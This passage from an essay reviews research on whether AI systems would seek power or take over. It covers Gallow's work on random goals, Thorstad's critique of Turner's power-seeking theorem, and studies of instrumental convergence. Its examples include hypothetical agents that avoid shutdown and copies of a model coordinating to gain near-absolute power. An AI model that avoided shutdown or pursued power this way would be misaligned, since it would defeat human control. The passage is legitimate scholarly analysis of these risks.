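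If failures are mostly variance, two copies given the same job will tend to go wrong in different ways rather than unite behind a strange goal. But copies can correct each other. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If 16 copies of the larger model above pooled their answers, they would have 2 points of bias and only half a point of variance. Incoherence would fall from 80 to 20 per cent, so the group would seem to pursue the wrong goal more consistently than any single copy. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, since an agent usually can't go back and try again, but copies could still compare plans before they act.

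### Would most goals lead to a takeover?

The paperclip maximiser has an obvious use for all the steel in the world, but it is less clear whether most other possible agents would behave similarly. Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it makes sense to pursue. He could use a billion dollars, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

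Gallow asks what an agent with unknown desires would pursue, assuming that its desires are picked at random from all possible ones. He finds that a rational agent would then be somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. (Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.) Gallow concludes that the biases he finds "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence is likely to bring catastrophe.

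But Gallow recognises that companies don't pick an AI's desires at random. Training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, which could be harmless. Training might also favour AIs that gather money, computers and information, if these help with the long projects companies want AIs to complete. Gallow's results don't show which effect is stronger, and he calls for more careful empirical work.

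Thorstad adds that an agent may seek some power without seeking nearly enough to disempower humanity. He would like to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe works only if many AIs want power so much that no other concern would stop them. A paperclip maximiser meets this condition by definition because it has no other concerns. A system that valued green tea a little too highly would also be misaligned, but not necessarily dangerous.

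Several researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares how many ways of assigning values to outcomes favour each choice. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room and end up in one of three states. If we shuffle the values of these four outcomes at random, shutting down will be best only a quarter of the time, so most of these agents would avoid it.

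Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the best of the twelve will be in Dreamland three quarters of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there, and we could make them safe by offering it. Thorstad is sympathetic to the objection that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but he points out that counting states is then little evidence of whether agents would avoid being shut down.

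These criticisms show that the general argument lacks a proof, but they don't show that powerful AIs would be safe. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines versions of the language model OLMo-3, treats the claim as dependent on how capable a system is and how strongly it pursues goals. In its test, another AI judges whether a model's answers show this kind of reasoning, but those answers may not match what the model would do with real power.

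*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents with different goals will seek power, but argues that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because which option gives it more power can depend on what it wants. The idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. A large group of copies that share an agent-neutral goal and can coordinate might have that chance long before any single copy would on its own.
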